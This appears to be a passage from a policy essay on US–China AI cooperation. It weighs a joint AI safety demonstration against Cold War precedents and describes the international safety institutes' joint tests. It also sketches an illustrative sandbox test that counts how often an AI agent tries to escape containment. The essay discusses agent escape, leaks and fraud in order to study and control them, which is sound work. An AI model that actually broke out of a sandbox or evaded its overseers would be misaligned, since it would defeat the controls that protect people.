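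Bessent came closest to describing a shared achievement when he spoke in New York of the need to show "how two nations can reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership." He was offering China recognition as one of two responsible leaders, much as a joint Moon landing would have done for the Soviet Union. Ten days later he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

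Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, thinks that Trump's belief in an American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve the discussions. A government sure of winning has little reason to share the victory, but it can exchange warnings without giving up any of its lead. Kennedy likewise welcomed modest projects with Moscow in 1962, once Glenn had reached orbit. Chan's point explains why Trump is free to talk to China about accidents, but it gives no reason to expect that he would slow American companies down.

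### What cooperation can and cannot reach

Officials and analysts in both countries mostly expect cooperation on dangers that neither government wants, such as criminals using AI to build biological weapons or agents that escape control. They expect much less cooperation on anything that affects which country leads in AI. Chan called "a grand bargain, or some kind of arms control treaty for AI" very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Cui Fan, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thinks Washington wants China to help manage the risks while the United States keeps its technological advantage.

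The limit is clearest on chips. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, where they had been able to rent computing power. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent therefore runs both the department that helped write the restrictions and the dialogue meant to build confidence. China threatened countermeasures the next day, but left chips out of its account of the summit. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and he may be right about a rule on human involvement in attacks. His claim is less true of testing, since a country that explains how it evaluates its best models also discloses something about what they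 can do.

Chinese officials favour wider rules, but in Shenzhen Trump opposed global regulation that he said could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. The two governments could reach an agreement without global rules, but Yuyuan Tantian's third proposal, for a framework that includes more countries, moves towards them. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that Washington might move slowly and that his state could try out arrangements first. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a strong test of the two governments' intentions, because they would have to impose duties on their own companies.

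Chinese scholars who support the talks are also cautious. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said strategic competition "cannot be easily changed" and the task was to stop domestic politics from taking the relationship hostage. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University will judge the summits by whether they create working arrangements that let presidents step into fewer disputes. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, is more critical and thinks the meetings served Beijing's aim of "dragging things out" and continuing to talk. The November results so far are consistent with his view, but also with Sun's, since a channel agreed in September could reasonably take more than two months to build.

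The talks also depend on trade relations. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes analysts' worries about chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the officials who manage the AI dialogue will be the ones fighting over tariffs. Events in Poland ended the American–Soviet space agreement in 1982, but the SALT limits survived because each side gained from the other's restraint. A working incident channel might last for the same reason if both governments come to rely on its warnings before the next serious quarrel.

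## Could a joint AI safety demonstration ease the rivalry?

The dialogue and the incident channel will work mostly out of public view. In a joint AI safety demonstration, institutions from both countries would publicly show, together, how to test, contain or monitor an AI system. Neither government has announced one, but researchers and commentators have proposed several kinds of joint work on AI safety, some of which the two countries could do in public.

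### How much the proposals would share

Matt Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) contains the most modest proposal. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls it "AI safety in parallel." Each country would keep building more capable systems and would reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other did. Officials would warn each other of new threats and compare ways of testing whether a model can, for example, discover new pathogens or evade human control. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus. He hopes the talks would improve testing in both countries and give each some idea of what the other was doing, because leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume there are none.

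Sheehan does not think this requires trust. American officials could not simply accept Beijing's assurance that it took a risk seriously, but a detailed conversation would often reveal whether anyone there had thought hard about it. He also expects the Americans to learn something, since China already requires companies to register and test models. He rules out trading chips for more Chinese work on safety, because he thinks governments do such work badly as a concession.

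Bucknall and colleagues, who consider closer forms of cooperation, judge that rivals could more easily work together on verification methods or shared protocols than on infrastructure or model evaluations. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, and the two sides can often agree beforehand what the check will reveal. Evaluators, however, may discover abilities that nobody knew a model had, and they may need privileged access to it. A joint demonstration would usually be an evaluation, so it would be one of the harder kinds of cooperation. But Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against joint evaluations, and they see little risk in rivals writing test questions together.

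*China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) comes closest to proposing a demonstration. In this China Daily article, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington suggests that the two countries hold red-team exercises, in which researchers look for ways to misuse a model. Academic or multilateral arrangements would protect companies' intellectual property. He also suggests joint research on containment and a shared record of incidents.

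Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, go much further and propose that the two countries build advanced AI together. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leading country could let its rival catch up at once by handing over a copy, but neither country would trust the other to hand over its best model. Goldstein and Salib therefore want both governments to put their AI investment into one laboratory that would stay ahead of all others. It would adapt its model into an American and a Chinese version, and the two countries would split the computing power for running them about equally.

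A joint laboratory, like Kennedy's joint landing, would mean sharing the prize itself, and a government that expects to win has little reason to agree to that. It also would not entirely remove the suspicion that led Goldstein and Salib to propose it. Each government could still suspect the other of having a better laboratory in secret, so the two would need a way to check.

None of these four proposals draws on Apollo–Soyuz. Sheehan cites no Cold War project. Bucknall and his co-authors mention the 1988 tests, the International Space Station and the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another with sensors of an agreed resolution. Castro points to cooperation between American and Soviet laboratories on nuclear security, although most of that work came after 1991. Goldstein and Salib discuss New START, a US–Russian nuclear treaty, mainly to argue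 that similar limits would not suit AI, because a country that gave up advanced AI would lose its civilian benefits too.

Other writers have looked beyond nuclear precedents. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* suggests modelling joint safety research on the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a centre in Austria where scientists from East and West worked together during the Cold War. ZNetwork's *The AI Race and the Space Race* does mention Kennedy's offers, quoting his 1963 speech to the United Nations. The preference for nuclear precedents makes sense, because nuclear scientists also had to reduce a danger without revealing what made the technology powerful.

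### The joint tests that already exist

Several governments already test AI models together. Their safety institutes formed an international network in 2024 and first met in San Francisco that November. Before the meeting, the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, called it an opportunity to keep China involved and argued that safety institutes could offer technical experts neutral ground. The British institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of the network: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member, and no Chinese institution is among the listed participants in the three exercises below.

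| Date | Took part | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Britain, Singapore, United States | One model on mathematics, reading and languages |
| February 2025 | All members except the United States | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages |
| July 2025 | All members except the United States | Whether AI agents leak information, help with fraud or can carry out cyberattacks |

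Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the three teams tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model, which others can download and run. The teams chose well-known benchmarks, or standard sets of questions, because they wanted to learn how to test together and did not expect to learn anything new about the model.

On school mathematics problems, the American team at first measured an accuracy of 96.4 percent, the British team 94.8 and the Singaporean team 89.9. The teams shared their code and records, reviewed the model's answers together, and traced the differences to how their programs extracted each answer and the limits they had set on its length. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2. On a reading test, the teams deliberately gave the model different instructions, and the scores ranged from 73.3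 to 82.7.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the February exercise on languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the same nine members took part in the agent tests and that the network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver.

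The July exercise was the largest the network had run. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the teams working on leaks and fraud used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Mandarin. Even in their best languages, one model behaved safely in about 57 percent of tasks and the other in about 35 percent. In an earlier exercise based on conversation, pass rates had reached about 99 percent. The models and subjects differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model may be less safe when it can act than when it only talks.

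The testers also learned that their own methods could easily mislead them. The AI models they used as judges disagreed with human reviewers about 23 percent of the time in one case and 28 percent in the other, usually because the models were too lenient. In the cyber tests, the agents ran into faults in the testing software on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have understated their abilities.

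The network has since focused more on the science of measurement. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that members confirmed a new name and mandate in San Diego in December 2025. The new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, omits the word "safety." In Seoul in 2026, the members discussed their first joint guidance for independent evaluators.

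A joint test could begin with people who already know each other, because American and Chinese researchers have closer contact than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a meeting at Fudan University in March 2026, where staff of the US-based Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars compared their countries' rules for the most advanced models.

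### What a demonstration could achieve

Trump and Xi announced no major breakthrough in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. They are expected to meet again at the December G20 summit in Miami. A joint test would give both leaders something specific to announce and take credit for. Trump could call it a safeguard that left American companies free, while Xi could cite it as proof that China was a responsible power. Before the September dialogue, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged officials to share safety research and look for other results they could deliver.

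Leaders who had taken credit for a successful joint demonstration might be less willing to let the talks collapse. The 1975 Apollo–Soyuz flight is little evidence for this, since Ford stopped using the word "détente" less than eight months later.

A test run by the two countries could offer China more recognition than a seat in the existing network. China would be one of two authors of the test, but it would join the network as an eleventh member, after the others had written the first guidance. Chinese officials seem to want credit for safety. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, proposed a "race to the top" on safety before the Beijing summit in May and spoke of checking the brakes before setting off. Such a race would still be a contest for prestige, but a country that published better tests to win it would also help its rival.

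Working contacts might help later, in an emergency or a negotiation. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws this lesson from permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. RAND argues that earlier engagement between the two countries helped make this possible, and that the lack of it hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together on nuclear security in the 1990s. The exchanges ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs, so such contacts can end as abruptly as they did in space.

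The best-supported benefit of a joint demonstration is a shared way of testing. In 2024 three friendly governments tested one model on the same mathematics questions, got scores more than five points apart, and resolved the difference by sharing their files. If Washington and Beijing published different figures for how often a model escaped its controls, each might accuse the other of hiding something. American and Soviet officials similarly accused each other of cheating over nuclear yields, partly because they had not agreed on how to measure them. A joint test would let American and Chinese scientists find such differences before anyone had a political reason to exploit them.

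### Objections, and how far they can be met

RAND mainly worries that safety methods can also make AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind the raters prefer. Developers can use this method to teach a model almost any values, including those of the Chinese Communist Party. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could also help someone train it to do so. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of chips.

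Safer systems might also encourage riskier uses. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which can let a driver go faster. American officials refused to give Pakistan permissive action links partly because they feared it would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. China might likewise put a slightly safer but still unreliable system into military use.

China's researchers would probably discover most of these methods anyway. RAND accepts this but argues that a lead of only a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. Sheehan replies that each method's effects on safety and capability should be compared. He would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The principle is sensible, but nobody can yet measure safety so precisely, and officials in both countries would be tempted to skew the estimate.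 RAND instead proposes keeping to less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting. A demonstration that used only a published model and published methods would reveal little more than either country could already learn for itself.

The American and Soviet governments controlled the spacecraft of 1975 and the nuclear devices of 1988, but private companies control the most capable American AI models. An American negotiator therefore cannot promise one as George Low could promise an Apollo. Companies do sometimes agree to government tests. In December 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1, which they had carried out before its release. But OpenAI would be much warier of Chinese testers than of British ones. Beijing has more power over its companies, so the two governments could offer different things. An open-weight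 model could be tested without anyone's consent, but the best open models usually trail the best closed ones.

Safety work also brings little prestige. When containment succeeds, the AI agent stays where it is, and there is nothing to show on television. Probably few people outside the field have heard of the July 2025 tests, whose main purpose was to improve testing methods. The 1988 nuclear tests weren't a spectacle either, but they mattered because officials needed the result. Low visibility can even help, since neither leader would lose much face if a technical exercise went badly. Still, the objection is largely right that a demonstration would give rivals little prestige to share, because a country would gain far more standing from having the world's best model than from sharing credit for a safety test.

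The AI race is still going on. Nixon could agree to a joint flight in 1972 because Americans had already walked on the Moon, but neither the United States nor China can feel so secure about AI. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* observes that, between the best and worst outcomes AI could bring, American and Chinese interests diverge over relative gains and the distribution of power.

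Supporters can reply that a safety test would not require either country to give up its lead. Dryden and Blagonravov could exchange scientific data during the Moon race for the same reason. This makes a demonstration feasible, but it also means that one would not address the main cause of the rivalry. Goldstein and Salib's laboratory would address that cause, which is why it is much harder to agree on.

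Critics could also fear that a successful demonstration would replace binding limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by Washington and Beijing, to restrict the scale of AI training and some dangerous research until development could proceed safely. Verification is a key part of their proposal because the two countries do not trust each other. A government that wanted to avoid such an agreement could point to a joint test as evidence that it was already acting.

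A demonstration can take the place of a limit only if the governments would otherwise have accepted one, and they are not close to accepting any. The greater danger is that officials who watched two laboratories contain a fairly weak model might conclude that they could contain a much stronger one. The testers could reduce this risk by choosing tasks hard enough for containment to fail and by stating plainly which systems their results do not cover.

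### An illustrative test

The following design is only an illustration. No government has proposed it, and the numbers are examples.

An American institute and a Chinese one each download the same open-weight model, chosen from a third country so that neither is testing the other's product. Each runs it as an agent inside a sandbox, a computing environment with no connection to the outside. They give the agent ordinary programming and office tasks, some of which require a file outside the sandbox. A second sealed barrier around the sandbox makes any escape harmless. The testers record how often the agent tries to get out and how often it succeeds.

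The two institutes first publish the exact version of the model, the tasks, the maximum length of its answers and the definition of an attempted escape. After the confusion over the mathematics scores, participants in the 2024 exercise discussed registering their plans in advance like this. Each institute builds its own sandbox to a common specification and carries out 1,000 runs at home. They then exchange complete records, and reviewers from both countries score the same sample, because AI judges have proved unreliable.

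Suppose that the agent tries to escape in about 10 percent of runs. The two measured rates will differ a little by chance. In 95 percent of such comparisons the gap should be smaller than

1.96 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 percentage points. A gap as large as the one between the American and Singaporean mathematics scores, 6.5 points, would therefore suggest a difference in the sandboxes or the scoring, and the teams would look for it in each other's code.

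If an institute saw no successful escape in its 1,000 runs, it could say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate in this test was below about 0.3 percent (3 ÷ 1,000). At that limit, an agent that ran a million times could still escape about 3,000 times. Both figures assume that the runs are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task would not be entirely independent, so the real uncertainty would be somewhat larger.

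The institutes publish a single report in English and Chinese on the same day. It includes anything they could not agree on but leaves out working escape routes. In an article that UK AISI describes, Canada's AI safety institute similarly argues that evaluators should explain their methods openly but withhold details that would help people misuse a model. For the public part, the two governments hold a drill in front of journalists, in which an agent breaks through the inner barrier and officials in Washington and Beijing warn each other over the incident channel.

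### How the design compares with the space and nuclear projects

| | 1975 flight | 1988 nuclear tests | Illustrative AI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | Crews stranded in orbit | Mistaken accusations of cheating | Agents that escape control |
| Low leakage | Only the joining parts had to match | Rules on what instruments could record | Published model and methods |
| Equal roles | Paired directors and crews | Each country supplied one device and measured both | Same test in both countries |
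| Visibility | Live television | Very little | Little, apart from the drill |
| Link to an agreement | The flight itself fulfilled it | A treaty awaiting ratification | The incident channel, if both governments commit |

Both governments have acknowledged the danger, but Washington's priorities may differ. According to AI Safety in China, Bessent said before the talks began that their goal was to stop powerful models from spreading to groups outside government control. A containment test would not prevent that spread, and such groups can already obtain open-weight models.

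Anyone can run a published model, so neither government would reveal much by testing one. That makes it a weaker gesture than the openness of 1988, which meant something because each side had secrets to protect. But laboratories in India or Brazil could repeat the work and check both countries' figures, so neither rival would have to trust the other.

A more informative test would use the companies' own best models. Each company would run the agreed tasks itself, and the other country would check the reported result without receiving the model. Bucknall and his co-authors discuss such "verifiable audits", but the related methods for checking what computing hardware has done are still at an early stage. They also warn that a rival could hide a flaw in a jointly built checking tool and later use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find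 flaws.

Equal roles would be easier to arrange than in 1975, when Apollo did most of the flying, because each institute could write half the tasks and supply one of the two directors. Public attention would be harder to get. Journalists might find a staged warning less interesting than a handshake in orbit, although after this year's incidents they would understand its purpose.

The test would probably matter only if it were linked to an agreement. The incident channel still needs a definition of an incident, and Bucknall et al. suggest that a shared definition could be a foundation for monitoring in both countries. Before the test, Washington and Beijing could agree that a successful escape, as the test defines it, is one of the events they must report to each other. Officials would then need the test's result, as American negotiators needed the yield measurements in 1988. If the model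 escaped in both laboratories, neither country would lose face, and both governments would have a stronger reason to agree on how quickly they must warn each other.
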